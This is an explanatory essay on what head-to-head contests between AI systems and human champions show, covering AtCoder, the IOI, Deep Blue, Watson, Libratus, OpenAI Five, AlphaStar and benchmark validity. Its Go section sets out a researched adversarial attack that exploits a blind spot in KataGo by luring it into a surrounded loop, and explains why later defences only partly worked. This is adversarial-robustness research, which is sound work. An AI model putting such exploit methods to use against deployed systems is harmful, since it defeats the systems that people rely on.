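# AI systems against human experts in coding competitions: what the contests show

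## Coding contests and what it means to enter a machine in one

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model to win the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming championship in Tokyo. In 2026 an OpenAI system outscored every human finalist in both divisions, heuristic and algorithm, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

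A result like that shows who scored more points on those days. Many people conclude much more from it, for instance that the machine is now the better programmer. Whether they are right depends on the kind of problems the organisers set, who the humans were, and exactly what the company entered.

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and a computer judges the programs. In a head-to-head contest, humans and an AI system attempt the same tasks under stated rules and are scored the same way. These contests come in two formats, which test rather different things.

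### Algorithm contests and heuristic contests

An algorithm contest consists of problems with exactly correct answers. For example, contestants might have to write a program that takes the weights of up to a million parcels and a target weight, and prints within two seconds how many pairs of parcels add up to exactly the target. They are given one worked example, in which the parcels weigh 3, 5, 5 and 7 kilograms, the target is 10, and the answer is 2.

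The obvious program compares every parcel with every other. For a million parcels, that takes about 500 billion comparisons, far too many to finish in two seconds. A better program goes through the list once and counts how often each weight has appeared so far. For each new parcel, it looks up how many earlier ones have the weight that would complete the target. That takes about a million steps and perhaps fifteen lines of code. Nearly all the work is in finding the method, and this is true of far harder problems too. Dębiak described the algorithm problems at AtCoder's finals as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

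The organisers judge each program on hidden tests, which are inputs that the contestants never see. Some are designed to catch specific mistakes. For example, if all million parcels weigh exactly half the target, the answer is about 500 billion. An ordinary 32-bit integer cannot hold a number much above two billion, so a program that stores its count in one will print a wrong answer. In most algorithm contests that program gets no points, even though it passes the worked example and most of the tests.

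Wrong attempts usually also carry a time penalty. The official page for AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points each. Total points decide the ranking, and ties go to the contestant who reached that total sooner, with five minutes added for each incorrect attempt.

A heuristic contest sets a single optimisation problem with no attainable perfect answer and ranks programs by the quality of their solutions. Suppose the depot must now deliver a thousand parcels with ten vans, each with a weight limit, and the score is the total distance driven. There are 10<sup>1000</sup> ways to assign the parcels to the vans, and each leaves the order of the stops undecided, so no program can search them all. Contestants write a crude program that works and then improve it for hours or weeks. A common technique is simulated annealing, in which the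 program makes small random changes to a plan and keeps those that shorten the route. Early on, it also keeps a few that lengthen the route, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre plan.

During the contest, a leaderboard shows provisional scores from a limited set of inputs. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as between 50 and 300 in AtCoder's regular contests. The ranking can change when the programs are tested on new inputs. Suppose the leader's program averages 410 kilometres on the provisional maps and a rival's averages 412, but the leader has, perhaps unintentionally, tuned the program to those maps. On a thousand new maps, the leader's average rises to 418 and the rival's stays at 412, so the rival wins with the shorter average. In AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the organisers ran such final tests on new inputs, using only each contestant's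 last submission. In its short contests, which last about four hours, AtCoder sometimes skips the final tests and keeps the provisional ranking.

### Four contests and their top humans

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs regular online contests in both formats, and the heuristic ones typically draw around 1,000 people. It selects twelve contestants in each division for the World Tour Finals based on a year of results in open contests, so the finalists are people who have just had an excellent year. First place in a qualifying contest earned 100 points towards the 2026 finals, second place 75, and thirtieth place 1. Short heuristic contests counted half as much.

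Codeforces is a website, started in 2009, that holds algorithm rounds of about two hours roughly once a week. Under the default rules that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted years ago, a 500-point problem loses two points every minute, and each earlier attempt takes off another 50. The site runs programs on only a small set of "pretests" during the round and on the main tests afterwards. Before the main tests, a competitor can earn 100 points by finding an input that breaks a rival's program. Each competitor has a rating, which is calculated from past results against rated opponents and used to predict future ones. The title of Legendary Grandmaster begins at 3,000, and the tenth-ranked user on the site's list in spring 2026 had 3,376.

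School pupils compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The 2026 IOI rules set three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day. Each task is worth 100 points and is divided into subtasks, so partial solutions earn points. The parcel problem, for example, might give 30 points to a program that handles a thousand parcels and the other 70 only to one that handles a million. Contestants may submit 50 times per task, normally no more than once a minute, and see their score on each subtask after every submission. Nearly 400 pupils from more than 90 countries and regions took part in 2026, and the top scorer, Xu Qiwen of Nanjing Foreign Language School, got 498.27 out of 600, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold medals.

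At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer. By ICPC's count, more than 70,000 people from over 3,100 universities take part, and about 140 teams reach the World Finals. A final lasts five hours, and there is no partial credit. Each rejected attempt at a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to the team's time. The top four teams win gold medals.

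The IOI, the ICPC and Codeforces draw from different populations. Gennady Korotkevich, whom many regard as the greatest competitive programmer ever, won six IOI gold medals as a schoolboy and two ICPC world titles as a student, but at 32 he can enter neither contest. On Codeforces, which has no such limits, he ranked eighth in that spring list. A system that outscores everyone at the IOI has beaten the strongest school pupils of one year, a formidable group that no longer includes Korotkevich.

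### What a company enters

An AI entered in a coding contest is usually a system with several parts. The central part is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this ability to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good results. Contest problems suit this method because tests can supply the reward automatically. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller of two Nvidia models this way, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 for any other.

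The model normally has tools. The most important is a code sandbox, an isolated environment where it can compile and run a program, read the error messages and try again. Human contestants can do the same at their workstations.

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while attempting a task, as opposed to during training. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at once. Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors for a live run on the 2026 IOI problems.

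The harness is the software that runs the model, often many times in parallel, tests the resulting programs and chooses what to submit. Harnesses differ a lot in size. The Decoder reported that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the company's 2026 AtCoder entry as a model with a small harness and no internet access. The Japanese company Sakana AI has entered an agent that draws on several frontier models rather than a single one.

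The harness's contribution can sometimes be measured. On the 2025 IOI problems, the larger of the two Nvidia models scored 304 points out of 600 with a single attempt at each problem, and 502 inside a harness that made 50 submissions per problem. For the live run a year later, Ficek and colleagues deliberately gave up some accuracy for speed by compressing their model. This cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points but let it produce text 3.7 times as fast. They expected to gain more from generating extra programs than they lost from each one being slightly weaker. How good "the model" was at that contest therefore depends on which of these numbers is meant.

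### From statement to accepted program

OpenAI used a large harness for its entry on the 2024 IOI problems, and the parcel problem can illustrate how it works. The harness first makes a separate version of the statement for each subtask, and the model then writes 10,000 programs for each version. Some programs compare every pair of parcels and are too slow. Some pair a parcel with itself, so they print 4 instead of 2 on the worked example. Others have the 32-bit fault, and some are correct.

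Only the organisers have the hidden tests, so the system makes its own. The model writes small programs that generate random inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The harness keeps 256 inputs that at least three quarters of the checkers accept, runs every candidate on them, and groups programs with identical outputs. If one of the inputs has enough matching pairs, the programs with the 32-bit fault end up in a different group from the correct ones.

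To choose what to submit, the harness then ranks the groups using a learned estimate of each program's quality, with deductions for errors and for failing the public examples. It submits the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask. Each submission from a group lowers that group's rank, so after repeated failures the harness moves on to other groups. Once a program earns full marks on a subtask, the harness stops working on that subtask.

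The system scored 213 points with this selection rule, whereas 50 submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection rule, it scored 362. The system had therefore generated many good programs that the rule failed to select.

Later systems moved some of this work into the model. Without being told to, OpenAI's o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and checked the fast program's answers against it on small inputs. Its harness simply took about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a similar shortcut that uses the length of the reasoning as a rough sign of correctness within each group. Other harnesses make more use of the judge. Ficek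 and colleagues' harness submits ten programs that differ as much as possible, feeds the subtask scores back into the next prompt, and repeats this for up to five rounds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar loop with 40 candidates a round.

In a heuristic contest, programs earn a score instead of being accepted as correct, so contestants keep writing, running and revising them until time runs out. Speed matters a lot because it allows more revisions. A person might refine a program a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions, according to an estimate in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

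### Three claims that often run together

The most modest claim is that a particular system won a particular contest. A scoreboard and a set of rules are nearly enough to support it, but it also matters who kept the score. OpenAI's system competed against the AtCoder finalists in an exhibition match, which was held alongside the official contest and compared the system with the finalists without making it eligible for the title. Nvidia ran its system live on the 2026 IOI problems without IOI supervision, and its developers report the run as an unofficial benchmark.

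A stronger claim is that this system is better than people at this kind of contest. That is a prediction about problems nobody has set yet, and one event is weak evidence for it, particularly in the heuristic format, where an entire final is one problem. Sakana AI's agent came 154th in one AtCoder heuristic contest in 2025 and 21st in another, each with over 1,000 human participants. At that stage it did best in four-hour contests where simulated annealing suited the problem, and it struggled with problems from two-week contests. Sakana AI reported that the agent later took first place in another four-hour contest, ahead of 804 humans. Understanding AI made a claim of this sort when it wrote that 2026 was probably the last time humans had a realistic chance against the top models in a programming competition. That may well be right, but showing it would take results from many contests, not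 the two finals alone.

The claim that this system is a better programmer goes much further. A contest problem comes with a complete statement, a definition of success and an automatic judge, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Professional programmers spend much of their time working out what a program should do or changing other people's code. There is some reason, however, to expect contest skill to carry over to this work. The training that improved the contest results of OpenAI's models also raised their scores on a set of 500 real software issues, and Imajuku and colleagues argue that AtCoder's heuristic tasks mirror industrial problems such as delivery routing and production planning. Ficek and colleagues warn that the findings on their own system may not hold outside competitive programming.

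## Matches between machines and champions in chess and other games

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games in New York. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion at tournament speed. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who attended the match, described it in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. They congratulated IBM's team but concluded that the machine was not yet better than the best human player.

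Some observers of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue thought that he had played the better chess and wasted his chances. They also pointed out that the machine had faced only one top player, whose style might have suited it. People now make similar arguments after coding contests. The Deep Blue match is useful for examining these arguments because the games are public and most of the people involved have since given their side.

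### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue tried every legal move from the current position, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, down to a certain depth. An evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, scored each position at that depth. The program then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would pick its best move.

Alpha-beta pruning saves a chess program a great deal of work by skipping replies that can't change its choice of move. Suppose White can move a bishop or capture a pawn. After the bishop move, Black has two replies, leading to positions worth +0.4 and +0.6 to White. Black will pick the first, so the bishop move is worth +0.4. After the capture, one of Black's replies leads to a position worth −2.0. The capture is therefore worth at most −2.0, and the program rejects it without examining Black's other replies.

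The rest of Deep Blue's strength came mostly from its hardware. Design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processors, describe 30 linked computers with 16 custom chess chips each, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. That makes about 36 billion in the three minutes the machine normally had for a move. C.J. Tan, the team's manager, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the slightly older 1996 version examined every line to a depth of 12 plies (a ply is one move by one side) and followed some lines further.

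Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as fast search, though people often call its approach brute force. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, at first wondered whether speed alone would be enough but came to doubt it, according to *A Match for All Seasons* (Chabris, 2002), a review of his memoir. The 1997 chips scored positions on some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. According to the slides, the aim was to include every evaluation term in the chess books plus one for each known weakness of computers. The team also gave the machine a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to guide it in the opening. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed the victory to the evaluation function and the database as well as the chips, the parallel hardware and the extended search of critical lines.

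### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov first played a machine built by the Deep Blue team in 1989, when he easily won two fast games against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. His first match with Deep Blue, six games at tournament speed, took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, and he lost the opening game. At one point the machine gave up a pawn in a way that struck him as human. He wrote in TIME's *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence* that he later learned it had done so because it had calculated every line up to the point, six moves later, where it won the pawn back.

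Once he understood that, he knew what to aim for. He won three of the remaining games and drew two, winning the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat recalled a consensus that he would have dominated more and more if the match had continued.

IBM's team was less sure. Tan told Horgan that Kasparov might have tired, and Murray Campbell, another of the machine's designers, said of altering the program between games, "We didn't do that, but we are allowed to." Kasparov now regards the single loss as the important event of both matches, and in MIT Technology Review's *I was there when AI mastered chess* (2022) he called it the writing on the wall. He was right about where chess was going, though in February 1996 he was still plainly the better player.

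### New York, 1997

IBM spent the next fifteen months preparing. It redesigned the chips, doubled the machine's speed and hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full time on its chess knowledge. Other grandmasters, including Miguel Illescas of Spain, tested the machine.

Kasparov had almost no games to study before the rematch, because Deep Blue had played none in public since Philadelphia. A challenger for the world title arrives with hundreds of published games, as Kasparov did. He had expected IBM to supply some of the machine's games, but he told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind in a conversation released by Talks at Google (2019) that the contract promised only games from official tournaments, and the machine hadn't played in any. Hsu explained in a talk, reported by Price (1998) in *Deep Blue*, that the chips for the first match arrived a month before it and the team assembled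 the machine only two weeks before play. This excuse is fair for 1996 but weaker for the rematch, because by the same account the new chips were working almost half a year ahead.

Kasparov won the first game with the slow, closed play that was then the standard strategy against computers. He tried the same approach in the second and lost badly.

Two moments in that second game caused most of the trouble. At move 37, Deep Blue could have gone after pawns with its queen. Instead it played a quiet bishop move that kept its advantage and left Kasparov with no counterplay. He did not believe a computer could find such a move. At the end, he resigned a position he could have drawn by checking the machine's king indefinitely. The machine had blundered one move earlier, and neither side noticed. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine not to miss such a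 draw.

Kasparov thought Deep Blue's brilliant move and its crude blunder looked like the work of two different players, and he suggested that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explained both moves by the depth of the program's search. Deep Blue took about 15 minutes to choose the brilliant bishop move because the score of a queen move fell as the search went deeper, so the program kept looking for something better. It could search deeply enough to find the bishop move, but the line that led to a draw was a few plies too long. A person who can find such a bishop move can usually see the draw too, but a program with a fixed search depth may miss it.

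Kasparov demanded the logs, the record of the machine's calculations, but IBM did not hand them over. According to Chabris, who sat in the control room throughout the match and saw no human intervention, the two sides agreed to have the logs printed and sealed. Weeks later, Kasparov complained that he still had not received the full set. IBM eventually put logs on its website.

Running the program again on the same position would not necessarily have settled the matter. Hsu had told Horgan in 1996 that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently on a second run, since hundreds of chips searching in parallel never finish in quite the same order. Kasparov also told Hassabis that IBM's operators rebooted the machine during games, as the contract allowed, and that nobody could reconstruct a game after that. This left the logs as almost the only evidence. IBM had an innocent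 explanation but held back the papers that supported it, which was a foolish way to treat an accusation of cheating, unless the company was happy to see Kasparov upset, as he believed.

The IBM team said that it could now change the program's style and evaluation from game to game. The rules permitted this, and human players also change their plans between games. But it means that the six games did not all test the same fixed program, and six games can establish little in any case.

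The next three games were drawn, though Kasparov missed wins in at least two of them. The score was level before the sixth game, but by all accounts he was demoralized. The game lasted 19 moves. On move seven he played a pawn move that lets White sacrifice a knight for a powerful attack, and Deep Blue made the sacrifice.

Schaeffer and Plaat assumed that Kasparov had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said in ChessBase's *What is Garry up to* that he allowed the sacrifice on purpose, because machines did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. That was sound reasoning about search programs, but in 2009 Illescas told the magazine *New in Chess* that the team had added the knight sacrifice to the machine's prepared openings on the morning of the game. The Chess Connoisseur (2009), in *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'*, reported that Kasparov replied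 angrily in a later issue.

If Illescas remembered correctly, the decisive move of the match came from a grandmaster's preparation and a stroke of luck. The move also did not win the game by itself. In *Blue funk*, Keene (1997) identified Kasparov's eleventh move as the losing error and noted that a grandmaster had reached equality from the same position the year before and published the analysis.

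### The third match that never came

Kasparov immediately asked for a rematch of ten games over twenty days. He wanted an independent organiser, since IBM had been "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor", and logs of ten earlier games in advance. The machine's designers would not commit to a rematch. "There are a lot of great chess players," one of them, Joe Hoane, said in Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. By October IBM had refused and was using the computer for work in finance and medicine.

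Hsu later tried to arrange another match, and in January 2000 he published an open letter saying that Kasparov had effectively backed down. The usual account omits this and ends with the company avoiding a rematch. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000) covered the letter. Chabris, who thought Deep Blue had won fairly, blamed both sides for the lost chance at another match. The record therefore consists of twelve games, in which Kasparov scored 6½ and two rather different machines scored a combined 5½.

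Twenty years later, Kasparov analysed the games with modern chess engines for his book *Deep Thinking*. He had expected to find that he had been unlucky against a great opponent, but he told O'Neill (2017), in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*, that Deep Blue had not played very well and that he had played "embarrassingly below my level". Spectators had admired Deep Blue's escape in the ending of game five, for example, but a modern engine shows within a minute that the ending was drawn to begin with, that Deep Blue then made a bad mistake, and that Kasparov missed the chance to win.

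Kasparov now says that IBM followed the letter of their agreement but broke its spirit, and he no longer accuses it of cheating. His book still details his suspicions of spying and human intervention, according to strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*. He also thinks he was objectively the stronger player in 1997 and could have stayed ahead of Deep Blue for two or three more years. He calls himself a sore loser and may be biased, but Schaeffer and Plaat, who had no stake in his reputation and admired the machine, said much the same within weeks of the match.

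### How long chess stayed close

Other programs soon provided the test that IBM had declined. The score in this table gives the human's points first.

| Date | Human | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
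| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, could practise against Deep Fritz before their 2002 match in Bahrain. He won two of the first three games by playing quietly for long-term advantages. He then lost one game through a blunder and another by resigning a position he could have drawn, and Chabris noted the similarity to Kasparov's match in New York. Experts still thought the human was the stronger player.

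Machines began to win these matches soon afterwards. Adams, one of the world's ten or so best players, lost five games and drew one against Hydra, a machine with special hardware. In 2006 Kramnik lost to a version of Deep Fritz that ran on an ordinary desktop computer. In one game he overlooked that the program could checkmate him on its next move.

Nobody has staged a major match on level terms since then, and there would be little point. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. Deep Blue's win in May 1997 was better evidence of where computer chess was heading than of whether computers were already stronger than people. Computers overtook people several years later, so it was a mistake to conclude in 1997 that they already had, and a bigger mistake to dismiss the win as a fluke.

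### People and programs on the same side

For some years, a human and a computer working together were stronger than either alone. Keene reported that in October 1996 a grandmaster lost 4½–3½ to the program Fritz working with a human partner, Ingo Althöfer. Kasparov took up the idea after his defeat, and in 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov heavily without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a draw because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculation.

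In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an internet tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, entered on its own in the same month that it beat Adams decisively, failed to reach the quarter-finals. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions their programs should examine for longer, and at noticing when the programs gave different answers. Kasparov concluded that when both sides have machines, a weak human with a better process beats a strong human with a worse one. He told Hassabis that a strong player can even be a handicap, because strong players want to play their own moves.

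In a 2014 online event, teams of humans and computers won 53 games and engines alone won 42, so people were still adding something. In June 2017, Hassabis asked Kasparov whether a human with a computer could still beat a computer, and Kasparov said yes. Two weeks earlier, Kasparov had told O'Neill that machines would inevitably surpass even these teams, in chess and in nearly any other discrete task.

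The clearest later evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines freely. Nearly every game at the top level is now a draw, whereas a human who still understood something the engines missed ought to win some. The advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone seems to have lasted about twenty years and then faded, though organisers had mostly stopped holding the tournaments that could have shown when it ended.

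### A quiz, a poker table and two video games

In chess, both sides have the same board and the same clock. In other games, the organisers had to decide what a machine could see and how fast it could act, and those decisions sometimes strongly affected the result.

IBM's next public contest was the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in February 2011. Its system, Watson, won a two-game match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history. Contestants may press their buttons only after the host finishes reading the clue, when a light comes on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and the go-ahead as an electronic signal. A mechanical plunger then pressed its button within about a hundredth of a second, while a person takes about twenty times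 as long to react to a light.

Jennings wrote afterwards that on a normal night nearly all the contestants know nearly all the answers, so buzzer timing decides the game. IBM's defence was that people can listen to the host and time the press in advance, which Watson could not do. Good players do this, but they cannot do it to the hundredth of a second on clue after clue. Watson could answer difficult questions in ordinary English, which was new, but the final score doesn't show whether it was better at this than Jennings, or by how much. A written test of the same clues would have measured that much more closely.

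Poker has a different problem because a bad player with good cards can beat an expert for an evening, and sometimes for a month. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. The humans finished about $733,000 ahead in play money, but this margin was slightly too small to rule out luck at the usual 95% standard.

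For its successor, Libratus, the researchers raised the number of hands to 120,000, played over twenty days in January 2017. They also had two professional teammates in separate rooms play each deal from opposite sides, so if Libratus held two aces against one, the other held those aces against Libratus. This largely cancelled out the luck of the cards. Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips, and the researchers put the odds of that happening by luck at about 1 in 5,000.

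Both sides also adapted during the match. The professionals compared notes each evening and looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Overnight, Libratus computed better replies to the bet sizes they had used most. IBM's changes to its program between games had annoyed Kasparov because they were secret and he had only six games. The professionals had three weeks and many thousands of hands in which to notice Libratus's changes and respond.

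OpenAI chose *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 its system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, the team OG, by two games to none. OG had won its title in the full game, but this match allowed only 17 of the more than 100 characters and left out some of the mechanics. A few days later OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Its 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

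The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2017. An OpenAI program beat a well-known professional on stage in a one-against-one version of the game, but some people who tried it at the event won by leading a crowd of the enemy's computer-controlled soldiers on a long chase around the map. Its training had not prepared it for that, and it slowly lost. A player with nothing to lose might well try such an experiment, which no professional would waste a stage match on.

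DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a war game where much of the skill is in giving orders quickly and choosing where to look. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. DeepMind stressed that it gave fewer orders per minute on average than they did. Critics soon pointed out that its rate in battle exceeded 1,000 a minute, with perfect aim, and that it could view every visible part of the map at once while its opponents had to move a camera. A version that had to use a camera then lost to MaNa in a live game.

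DeepMind changed the rules in response to the criticism. The version it published in October 2019 saw the game through the in-game camera and could give at most 22 orders in any five seconds. Playing under assumed names on the public servers, it ranked above 99.8% of active players. This was a remarkable result for a program, but well short of what ten straight wins over professionals had suggested.

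### Blind spots in Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of the century, by four games to one.

Game four, the only one AlphaGo lost, is the most informative of the five. AlphaGo was comfortably ahead when Lee placed a stone in the middle of its territory at move 78. It had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but its estimate still had it winning until about eight moves later, when the estimate fell sharply. It then played a series of pointless moves and resigned. Besides missing one move, AlphaGo had badly misjudged who was winning in a certain kind of position, and nothing in the program detected the error.

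DeepMind's next versions of AlphaGo won 60 fast games in a row online and then beat the world's top-ranked Go player 3–0 in 2017. For several years, nobody had a good reason to doubt that further training had fixed the problem.

In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human. This is far easier than learning to play Go well, and ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. Yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was searching deeply enough to play well above human level.

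*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a two-stage attack on KataGo, with game records. The attacker first builds a small group and lets the victim surround it with a closed loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop. KataGo seems to treat such a loop as safe when it is not, and doesn't defend it until too late. In one game, a human's capture of the loop was guaranteed by move 189, and the human took it off the board at move 237.

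People can do this without a computer's help. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert but not a professional, learned the method and beat several leading programs with it, including KataGo when it examined 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which it normally beats even top professionals. On a popular Go server, the same author won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, which the researchers had no connection with.

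Defences have worked only in part. KataGo's developer added positions with such loops to its training, which stopped the original attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that defence and two others: many rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The new attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo's repaired network, and most of the successful attacks were still variations on the loop. Fixing the known form of a weakness evidently does little to stop close variants, even in Go, where the rules are simple and anyone can generate as much training data as they like.

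A program can beat champions and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. Champions try to play good Go, which almost never produces a large loop around an enemy group. Their games therefore tested KataGo's predecessors thoroughly on the positions that strong players reach, but hardly at all on others. Matches against the best players under fair rules are needed to show that a program beats champions, but testing whether it can be exploited requires people who have a copy of it, plenty of time and a reason to look for weaknesses. In Go, the second kind of evidence came about six years after the first.

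The weakness matters less in a coding contest than in Go because contestants can't steer each other into awkward positions. On Codeforces they can look for inputs that break a rival's program, but only after the rival has written it. Only the problem setters can target a machine's blind spots, and they normally write problems to distinguish stronger human contestants from weaker ones.

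## What a head-to-head result can measure in principle

An AI system might outscore every finalist at a coding contest under rules that both sides accepted beforehand. Calling it the better programmer would still assume that the contest measures programming ability and that the result would hold elsewhere. Psychologists have studied such assumptions since the 1950s, mostly for tests of people, and much of their work also applies to machines.

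### From a score to "better programmer"

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or programming ability. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) illustrates this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for an examiner who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The claim would be stronger if friends rated the high scorers as tense, if anxious patients scored higher than other people, and if the scores were unrelated to career plans.

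If AtCoder results correlate from year to year, this year's can be used to predict next year's. Showing that they measure programming ability takes much more evidence, for instance that high scorers also write code colleagues can rely on, and that scores don't depend mainly on typing speed or memory of old problems.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A contest could measure the ability to invent algorithms very well and still rank contestants differently from a contest with another time limit. For example, Sakana AI's agent did better in short contests than on problems from long ones.

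The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Concluding that it reasons like a human expert takes much more evidence than concluding that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. If a system wins at AtCoder, the claim that it will also do well on ICPC problems goes only a little beyond the result, and anyone with access to the system can check it. The claim that it is a better programmer than its human opponents goes much further, and no single additional test would establish it.

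*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common ways a measure can fail to capture the ability it is meant to measure. It may cover only part of that ability, as contests do when they leave out unclear requirements and work with other people's code. The score may also rise because of something other than that ability. On Codeforces, where a 500-point problem loses two points a minute, a system that solves it in one minute gets 38 points more than a person who submits identical code after twenty. That difference is a flaw if the score is used to support a claim about code quality, but not if the claim is about speed.

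Tests of AI systems are often weak in these respects. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrow one, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding that such gaps make many benchmarks largely useless. Live coding contests, with new problems and strong human opponents, support narrow claims rather well.

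Even for people, the link between contests and good engineering is disputed. In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a model to predict which employees would perform well, and it gave a negative weight to having entered programming contests. Peter Norvig of Google mentioned this in a talk. *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) explains why the finding shows little. If a basketball team hires half its players only for how high they jump and the rest for how well they play, the best jumpers will be its worst players. Google had similarly hired some people largely for their contest results. Furrow, who later became an engineering lead for the company's Code Jam contest, got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience. Norvig has since said that the correlation disappeared once there was more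 data.

### Skill and the way an entrant acquired it

Even if people who win coding contests are usually good engineers, the same might not be true of machines that win them. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and could probably have learned many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this reasoning does not apply to a chess program, because its makers can give it skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying training data. OpenAI's *Dota 2* system, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play. With enough data, a program could master any video game by storing good responses to a huge number of situations and looking up the nearest match, without being able to do anything else.

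Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by their value. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the initial system and the best solution to its training tasks.

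A contest would give equal scores to two entrants that both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, even if one needed far more experience to get there. Suppose both start with priors of 0.2, and each entrant's value is its skill times the task's difficulty, divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its value is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. The second learns slowly and must receive the same information many times, so its experience is 2.3 and its value is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2.

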